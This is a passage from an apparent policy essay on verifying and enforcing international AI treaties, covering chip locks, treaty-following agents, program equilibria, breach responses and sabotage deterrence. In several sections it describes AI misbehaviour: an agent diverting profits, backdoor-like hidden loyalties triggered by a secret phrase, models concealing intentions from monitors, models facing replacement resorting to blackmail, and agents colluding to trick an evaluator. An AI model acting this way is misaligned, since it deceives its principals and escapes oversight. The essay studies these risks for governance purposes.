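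Even if a chip's design is honest, the manufacturer could alter some of the devices it builds. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change at the factory can affect a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one device in every thousand in detail. If the factory had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had altered 320, which could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the chance would be only 27 per cent.

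Whoever signs the updates has the most power, because they can loosen the rules or switch off the chips. If an American company held the only signing key, Washington might be able to shut down Cedar. Ansari expects many states to reject an off switch that gives a rival that leverage. Dividing the key among several governments reduces the danger, but then each government has to protect its own part from theft.

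### If a state seizes the equipment

These arrangements fail in different ways when a government decides to take what is on its territory.

| What the state seizes | What follows |
|---|---|
| A deposit in one of its banks | The owner has lost its money whether it complies or not, so the deposit no longer deters it |
| Another party's unlocked chips | The state gains computing power, and the owner has less to lose by cheating |
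| A jointly held facility | The state gains every party's chips there, and perhaps their models |
| Factories that supply the others | The state can now cut off the rest |
| Chips that only report | The state can use them freely, but the others notice that the reports have stopped |
| Chips that block | The chips stop when their permissions expire, unless engineers break the locks |
| One party's signing key | The state can consent in that party's name, but needs k − 1 other keys to approve anything |

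Locks make seized chips much better hostages by Williamson's test, because the holder cannot use them without the owner's permission. How long the locks hold depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably defeat the best enclosures of 2025, but they could not estimate the cost per chip. They also warned that a state which openly abandoned a treaty might put thousands of experts to work on defeating the locks. A software flaw might let those experts unlock every chip at once.

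Physical tampering would be slower. Suppose a thousand technicians can each free one chip a day. They would need most of a year to free the 320,000 chips required to exceed the 10²⁷ cap in 90 days, which gives the other parties time to respond. However, they could free the 320 chips required to exceed MIRI's limit in less than a day.

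## Using AI systems to guarantee an agreement

A chip lock can enforce a limit on computing, but it can't make Alder share its profits or keep its software out of Cedar's networks. AI systems increasingly do such work for their owners, so the parties could try building systems that will keep the agreement.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered how arms control would differ between nuclear weapons and software that matches skilled humans and designs its own successors. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a treaty on AI would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, and that a state that succeeded in cheating secretly could withstand later sanctions. But they thought early AI systems might help, because any powers that gained a decisive advantage from them could use them to enforce safety rules and slow later steps in AI development.

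That plan requires somebody to have won already. In a more modest version, each party binds only its own AI systems to the agreement. A government can't show its rivals what its leaders intend or bind its next leaders. But an AI system is a file, so rivals could in principle inspect it, test it on thousands of invented situations, and later confirm that nobody has changed it, and it would behave the same way after an election.

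### A deal between two firms

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, agree to follow the same safety measures and split all profits from advanced AI, so that neither has to race. Alder develops advanced AI first, and the AI earns $100 billion, half of which Alder owes to Birch. But Alder has told the AI to maximise the value of Alder's shares. The AI sets up a second AI, which earns $80 billion of the $100 billion under another name and sends the money directly to Alder's shareholders. Alder's books show only $20 billion, so Birch gets $10 billion instead of $50 billion.

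Birch would struggle to recover money that never passed through Alder, even if it found out. The AI might also corrupt the court case. Nobody at Alder has to order any of this, because an AI that serves its owner and respects no other limit could come up with it on its own. Birch can foresee this, so it will turn down the deal even if Alder's directors are honest.

This example comes from research on *law-following AI*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for systems that obey their owners except where that would break the law. Under the suggested remedy, both firms would promise that all their advanced AI agents will follow the law and treat themselves as bound by the deal. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would examine the agents. Both firms would read unclear terms in the way that restricts the agents more, and neither could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal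 access to it.

American courts could still help Birch. Alder and Cedar have no court in common, so their agents would have to follow the agreement itself.

### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes AI agents that follow a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. The article contrasts these with AI "henchmen", which break the treaty whenever they judge that doing so would help their state. Other states can't tell whether the government ordered such a breach, so they may assume it did. A government that intends to comply would then have trouble proving it.

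Henchmen would also remove some of the checks that human staff provide. They have no scruples about an illegal order, no career to lose and little reason to talk to a journalist. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

Suppose Cedar's managers ask a treaty-following agent to prepare two training runs of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and then merge the models. Each run is below the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but together they exceed it. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that the plan might breach, consider each one's plausible readings, and consult any official rulings. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse if it was higher than the treaty allows.

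Such agents might also help when one party is growing stronger. In the earlier example, Cedar treated Alder's promise of 50 a month as worth only 36. If Alder's AI systems made the payments and would refuse to stop, Cedar could count on the full 50. At the same discount factor, those payments would be worth 1,000 to Cedar, more than the 800 it would get from a showdown, so Cedar would wait.

The promise would last only until Alder replaced those systems. The treaty could require the agents to make sure every later generation of systems follows it too. But *Treaty-Following AI* notes that this might require more authority than most states would hand over, and that a misaligned agent could abuse that authority.

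### Who decides what the treaty means?

Whether two merged runs count as one depends on how the treaty is interpreted. By default, the agents would apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. An agent that knew the cap was meant to slow the growth of capabilities would probably refuse to merge the runs. But governments' lawyers often choose the most favourable reading they can defend, and *Treaty-Following AI* expects states to want the same from their agents. Alder's and Cedar's agents might then follow different rules under the same text.

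The Convention also requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied the treaty in practice, so a party has a reason to plant false records of that practice online. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian items a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Agents that consulted only authenticated records would be harder to fool.

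Alternatively, the parties could define the important terms precisely and appoint a panel of human arbitrators whose rulings every agent must follow. The panel could rule on hypothetical cases, such as the merged runs, before anyone tried them. This would give the panel a lot of power, and a state might leave the treaty if the rulings strayed too far from what it had agreed to.

### Checking how the agents were built

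Cedar's promise to use treaty-following agents is worth little unless Alder can check that Cedar is keeping it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests several ways to do this. Inspectors could confirm that the weights running in a data centre match those of an approved model. They could measure energy use to see whether an agent is doing more reasoning than its written record shows. All the agents could also connect through a certified server, where a third party's AI would re-examine a random sample of their legal judgments.

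The article also raises serious objections to its own proposal. A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its decision, and when developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it can learn to hide them. Training that rewards pleasing answers may produce legal opinions that suit the model's owner. A very capable agent might defend a breach so skilfully that human lawyers could not find the flaw in its argument.

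A team of agents could also breach a treaty even though each member's work looked lawful. One might order electricity, another reserve chips and a third clean the data, and each could conclude that if anything was illegal, it was what the others did. According to the article, today's agents are too brittle for the job, and the scheme is meant for more capable ones expected before long.

### Programs that read each other

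Game theorists have studied what players can achieve when inspection works perfectly. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative program to work from 1984. That program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

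In the payoffs used earlier, a party gets 5 for exceeding the cap alone, 3 if both comply and 1 if both exceed it. We also assume that a party gets 0 for complying alone. If Birch submits the copy-only program and Alder does too, both comply and Alder gets 3. If Alder instead submits a program that always exceeds the cap, Birch's program reads it and exceeds the cap too, so Alder gets 1. If Alder submits one that always complies, Birch's program still exceeds the cap and Alder gets 0. Alder's best choice is therefore to submit the copy, even if the two never meet again.

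This works in a single round because Birch detects and responds to Alder's plan before Alder has gained anything from it. But two programs that always exceed the cap are also in equilibrium, so the parties still have to coordinate on the better outcome.

They might also settle on an unfair deal. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate Tennenholtz's main theorem, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. Each party in this game can always secure 1, so programs could sustain a deal in which Birch always complies and Alder exceeds the cap half the time. Alder would average 4 and Birch 1.5, and Birch would have no better option as long as Alder's program punished any other choice.

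### Repairing the copy-only program

The copy-only program is brittle. If Birch's engineers add a comment to the code or correct a harmless error, the two programs no longer match and both parties race. Alder and Cedar train their own models, whose billions of parameters would never be identical.

One repair is a program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out an earlier result that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other first. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

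A program can instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that the rules of the game deal with programs that never finish, for example by counting them as defecting. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution was to have the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action.

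With ε at 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs runs through 20 programs on average. The last one complies without running a simulation, so the program that simulated it also complies, and so does every other program back to the start. If Alder submits a program that always exceeds the cap, Birch's program still complies 5 per cent of the time, so Alder averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far below the 3 it would get by complying. Birch's program responds only to behaviour, so it treats two programs that act the same way alike, even if they are written differently.

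With three parties, the number of simulations can grow quickly. If Alder's program simulates both Birch's and Cedar's, and each of those usually simulates two others in turn, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. The tenth generation would contain more than 600 simulations. Simulating one rival at random avoids this growth, but if Alder's program then sees Birch exceed the cap, it can't tell whether Birch cheated first or was punishing Cedar.

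Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game they will simulate, so the process always ends. Each program also sees what every player did in earlier rounds. Such programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than it could secure for itself. Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot achieve all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

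Alder would need a working copy of Cedar's program to simulate it. If the program is Cedar's best AI model, Cedar would be giving away its most valuable secret. The parties could run the simulations in a sealed joint facility, or use a small program that decides only whether to comply. They also may not have to reveal everything. Duclaux and colleagues also let programs play the prisoner's dilemma with only partial information about each other, and found that cooperation increased with transparency.

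### Holding a party to its program

The theory assumes that each player must use the program it submits, and cryptography can partly enforce this. Each party first publishes a fingerprint of its program, and the parties reveal their programs only after all the fingerprints are public. If Cedar rewrote its program after reading Alder's, the new version would not match Cedar's fingerprint. Proofs like FlashProve's could then show that Cedar used the program that matches its fingerprint.

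Something still has to carry out the decision. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on many computers at once and controls digital money, can pay out a deposit without anyone's permission. It could punish Alder automatically, but it can't detect what happens in a data centre, so somebody has to report whether Alder exceeded the cap. A program connected to chip locks could instead block the run. Either commitment is only as reliable as the inspectors' reports or the locks it depends on.

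### Tests with AI models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested what makes current AI models cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a three-player public goods game, in which each player does best by letting the others contribute
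- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other

The models played each game unchanged and under four added arrangements. In the first, they played repeatedly with the same partner. In the second, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. The third added a *mediator*, a program that acts for the players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can comply for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The fourth let players agree on a contract with payments that depend on their actions. With the payoffs above, a contract that made anyone who exceeded the cap pay the other party 3 would cut a lone cheater's payoff from 5 to 2. Complying would then be the better choice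 whatever the other party did.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
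| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added arrangement such as a mediator or contract, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. This supports the concern about henchmen, since models told to serve only their own side did so. The results also suggest that the right rules can produce cooperation even among selfish agents. The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

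The gains from contracts were uneven. When all six models were equally common, the two versions of Gemini earned 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues thought Claude was sometimes too generous. A state whose negotiating agent had the same weakness could end up bound to a poor deal.

These results are weak evidence of whether states would cooperate. Mediators and contracts did best, but the experiment's software always carried them out. Alder and Cedar would first need collateral or locks to make a contract binding. Repetition requires no enforceable commitment, so it is the closest match to an agreement without an outside enforcer. But even in the repeated games, the models were given the payoffs and an exact record of their partners' actions, and none could gain a decisive lead that ended the game. The researchers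 left the study of programs that read each other to future work.

### Unbound models and hidden loyalties

Even if Cedar's declared agents follow the treaty, Cedar may have undeclared ones. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many chips unmonitored. A model running on them could plan a forbidden training run or attack a rival's network. Cedar's staff could also start a forbidden run themselves. Either way, the run would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, so counting chips remains necessary.

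The approach should work better as AI does more of the labour. If Cedar needed thousands of agents to carry out a secret project, it would have to run them all on unbound models, which takes far more hardware than running one planner. Whistleblowers become less useful as fewer people do the work, so treaty-following agents could partly replace them.

An approved agent might also have a hidden loyalty. Cedar could train it to follow the treaty unless it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase were six words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, and inspectors who tried a trillion of them would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. Searching the training data or studying the model's inner workings might reveal a loyalty that such tests miss, but researchers can't yet do either well enough to rule one out. Alder and Cedar could make a hidden loyalty harder to plant by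 training the agent together on data that both had checked.

Current models also break rules without being trained to. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to. Those tests were staged, but the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was real. According to reports cited by Duclaux and colleagues, OpenAI's agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. If Alder's and Cedar's agents cooperated like this against their supervisors, neither party could rely on its agents to watch the other's.

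Ordinary errors would matter too. If inspectors tried 3,000 representative situations and found no breach, they could be 95 per cent confident that the agent breaks the treaty in fewer than one decision in 1,000. An agent that made 100,000 decisions a year could still commit almost 100 breaches annually, and Birch would have to work out whether Cedar had ordered any of them. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends holding a state responsible for whatever its agents do, even when they disobey it. Cedar could then no longer blame a disobedient agent, but it would also have to answer for accidents, even if it had acted honestly.

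## What the parties do after a breach

If Cedar breaks the agreement and there is no outside enforcer, Alder, Birch and their governments have to punish it themselves. Doing so also harms them, because sanctions reduce their own trade and racing puts them in more danger. In a larger coalition, each party would also prefer to leave the punishing to another. Suppose that punishing a cheater discourages the next one, which gives each of ten parties a gain of 1, but the party that does the punishing loses 4. The group gains 6 overall, but the punisher ends up 3 worse off, so no party would act alone.

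A cheater can also ask for forgiveness. Say Birch catches Cedar after six months, and Cedar offers to return to the cap at once. With the payoffs used earlier, Birch gets 3 a month if it accepts, and only 1 if it insists on the nine months of racing needed to deter such a breach. If Cedar expects Birch to accept, it has little reason to fear discovery. A penalty that benefits the party imposing it would be more credible. If Cedar had to stay under the cap while Birch exceeded it, Cedar would get 0 a month and Birch 5, and six months of this would be enough to deter Cedar. But Birch's extra training runs might endanger everyone, so making Cedar hand over chips or money would be safer.

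### Help or punishment?

Scholars of treaties disagree about how often punishment is needed. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties deliberately. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules routinely, so anyone who proposes a violation has to persuade the rest. The paper traces most apparent breaches to unclear wording, to states that lack the means to comply, and to the time it takes to change an economy or a society. It describes sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

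All three causes could arise under the AI cap. Alder might honestly believe that the 10²⁷ FLOP limit covers only pretraining, and leave reinforcement learning out of its count. A small country that joined later might lack inspectors who can find unregistered chips, or might need two years to build a register. A ruling on what the cap covers would help in the first case, trained inspectors in the second and an extension in the third, but sanctions would not help in any of them.

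Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They asked how to weigh Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defended their view as a useful working assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states usually comply with treaties but offered a different explanation. States choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues called the size of the change a treaty demands its *depth*. They imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few mistakes at its concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra switched to easier music.

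In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of a treaty as the tariff cuts get deeper. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the history of trade agreements fits the pattern. Members of the GATT, the main trade agreement after the Second World War, authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed on deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

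Arms control fits the pattern less well. The SALT II agreement of 1979 was shallow, since it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. But the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that these treaties were exceptions, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing.

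The White House accord of 2026 is shallow by this measure, while a cap low enough to hold back frontier developers would be deep and would need strong penalties. But both schools can be right about different breaches, so the parties need a way to tell a misreading from a deliberate breach, and concealment helps them do that. If Alder had misread the cap, it would have listed the run in its declarations. A party that moves chips to an undeclared building probably knows what the rule means.

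### Four broken treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons entirely, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union, a member from the start, ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox. The convention had no inspectors. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States voiced its suspicions, but Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

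The United States and Britain responded to the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention mainly with pressure and help. Russia admitted the secret weapons programme in 1992 and agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the visits soon stopped, and outsiders never saw the main military laboratories. The United States also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 2001 it rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention, partly because cheaters could still hide work at undeclared sites. According to Wasil and colleagues, it also wanted to protect companies' secrets.

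The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Rivals could count each other's ships but had trouble telling how much they weighed. Downs and colleagues cite breaches by the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and by the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, each 20 per cent over its announced size. The British discovered the *Gorizia*'s excess by accident in 1936, when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it suspected. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. Downs and colleagues also count the giant battleship *Yamato* as a breach, but Japan laid it down only after the treaty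 had expired.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections, including the watch on the factory gate at Votkinsk, ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. American officials later said that Russia had fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test might have been legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied the charge. After years of fruitless talks, the United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of its own within three weeks. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either.

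In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. International inspectors confirmed violations, and UN sanctions followed from 2006. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits and intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. As American sanctions returned, Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran responded to this punishment by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, which made later violations harder to detect.

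The Iran nuclear deal had an enforcement clause called *snapback*. Any remaining party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the effect of the veto, so a friend of Iran could not use it to block the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The clause restored the legal duty to apply the sanctions, but it could not force Russia and China to comply, and both refused to recognise them.

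These are famous failures, so they are weak evidence of how often states keep their word. They do show how long a breach can go undiscovered without inspectors. Biopreparat ran for 16 years before Pasechnik defected. They also support the managerial school's complaint that sanctions are mostly a tool for strong states against weak ones, since Iran was the only one of these violators to face heavy economic penalties for its breach. In an agreement between the United States and China, neither party would be as vulnerable to such penalties as Iran.

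### From a question to a strike

Governments usually start with mild responses to a breach and move to harsher ones if those fail. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out such a sequence for AI. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, and is separate from MIRI's proposal for an American-Chinese council. The treaty would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto.

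Suppose the United States suspects that China has an undeclared data centre. It would notify China, which would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days, compared with the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. If the United States found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the council for a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Eight votes would approve the inspection if all members took part, and China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The whole process could take about a week, which is fast enough to interrupt most of a 90-day training run.

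If the council found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, order China to hand over chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Handing over chips would suit a deliberate breach, since it weakens the cheater and compensates the other parties. But the council would have no police to collect the chips.

Members could also withdraw the benefits of belonging, such as access to approved models or a vote in the agency. This has been slow elsewhere. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, but the members didn't suspend its rights until April 2021. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia protected it in the Security Council. A response in kind can be quicker. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and then suspended its participation in 2023. Within four months, the United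 States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, so they lost some information but didn't immediately start a new arms race.

Stopping sales of new chips would hurt a developer, but it could finish a training run on chips it already has before the shortage mattered. Wider sanctions, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, depend on how many countries join in. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates cannot impose sanctions, and a veto in the Security Council can stop the UN from doing so. An AI agreement could include a snapback clause, under which sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto would leave the sanctions in place.

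As a last resort, the draft allows *protective actions*. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the agency certified that the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that spelling out these terms makes the threat clearer and limits abuse.

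Two features of the draft make abuse more likely. First, it presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a state could call a small violation grounds for an attack. Second, the attacking state judges the evidence itself, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers dispute that this right covers attacks on a threat that has not yet materialised. In 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor.

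### Leaving with notice

A party that wants to escape the rules can also withdraw. Most arms treaties allow this if the state itself decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the INF Treaty required six months. Notice periods may offer little protection, however. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

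*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a twelve-month withdrawal period, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. After leaving the treaty, the state would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence, so the ban would in effect still apply to it.

A twelve-month notice period would suit a government that objected to the agency but did not want to race. A government that left in order to race would keep its chips and might start training the day it gave notice. The year would then help the others only if they used it to prepare. A twelve-month period would also fit poorly with the two-year cap among Alder, Birch and Cedar, because notice given halfway through would not take effect before the cap expired. Requiring a departing party to move its chips into joint custody within weeks would protect the others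 better than a long notice period.

### Sabotage as a standing threat

States can threaten one another's data centres without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers would sabotage any rival close to superintelligence, and that fear of this could keep all of them from trying to build it. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like it may arise by default, with sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

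Nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping an AI project before it succeeds. Rivals must therefore be able to see the project, recognise when it becomes intolerable, and damage it enough to matter. MAIM's proponents suggest that the trigger be an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

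IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence; it will therefore sabotage the attempt; and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The argument needs all three to hold, so someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument only a 34 per cent chance.

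Critics have challenged nearly every step in the argument for MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to watch one another's progress than MAIM assumes. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time a recursion is obvious, it may be too late to respond. MAIM's proponents suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis argues that this is circular if rivals need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

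Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. States could start with vague warnings and clarify them in talks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) favours clear public red lines for the United States but undisclosed options for responding.

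The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a recursion would happen inside a company's computers and look like its ordinary work. Vagueness also tempts a developer to go a little further each month and see what happens.

Even well-timed sabotage might only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in a 90-day training run, the remaining chips could finish it 11 days late. Developers can also restart a corrupted run from an earlier saved state. In the war games Abecassis took part in, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. To deter a determined state, rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated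 to AI, and that would be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. Sabotage would show the developer how seriously its rivals take the project and force it to spend money on protection. If the developer continued anyway, its rivals would learn how determined it was. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it implies that the threat may not deter the state that most needs deterring.

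The remaining dispute is over escalation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the unmistakable signal to respond that a launch provides in nuclear deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. It also raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets in a war if armed forces relied on their AI. Researchers at RAND warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supports part of that reply, arguing that rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a threat to their country's survival, whether or not anyone adopts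 MAIM as a policy.

The reply is convincing about the motive for sabotage, which exists without any doctrine, but it is a weaker case for keeping data centres easy to attack, which MAIM also requires. A government that expects sabotage will want to protect its data centres, and its rivals may take that as preparation to race. The threat of sabotage has a clearer trigger when it backs an agreement, because a refused inspection or an undeclared data centre is easier to recognise than a recursion. Abecassis similarly recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

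### If the cheater is already too far ahead

Each of these responses works only if Cedar still needs something from the others or has reason to fear them, and neither would be true if Cedar had a decisive lead.

| Response | How Cedar could defeat it with a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Refuse to answer, because no penalty it fears would follow |
| Dispute settlement | Ignore the ruling |
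| Loss of benefits | Use its own models, which are better than any the others could withhold |
| Chip denial | Use the chips it has, and have its AI design and make more |
| Sanctions | Replace the missing imports, or threaten the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage or force | Block the attack, move copies of its model elsewhere, or disarm the attackers first |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why nuclear deterrence might not hold such a leader back. In its model, a first strike on a nuclear rival pays only if the prize is worth more than

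[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of disarming the rival completely. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,100 if that chance is 10 per cent. If the strike is certain to succeed, any prize above 10 is enough. The paper assumes that a country with AI at human level or beyond would dominate its rivals completely, so they could not threaten a second strike. If AI gave Cedar a large lead but left some submarines safe, retaliation would still deter it.

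The others therefore have to act before the lead becomes decisive, but starting with mild responses is meant to give an honest party time to explain and a cheater time to back down. If inspectors discover Cedar's run on day 80 of 90, a week of questions uses up most of the time left, but an immediate airstrike might hit a legal project. The parties could agree in advance that any suspected run must stop until inspectors have seen it. A false accusation would then delay an honest developer by about a week, and if a developer refused to stop, the others would have stronger grounds for harsher measures while those could still work.

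## How agreements become too rigid to change

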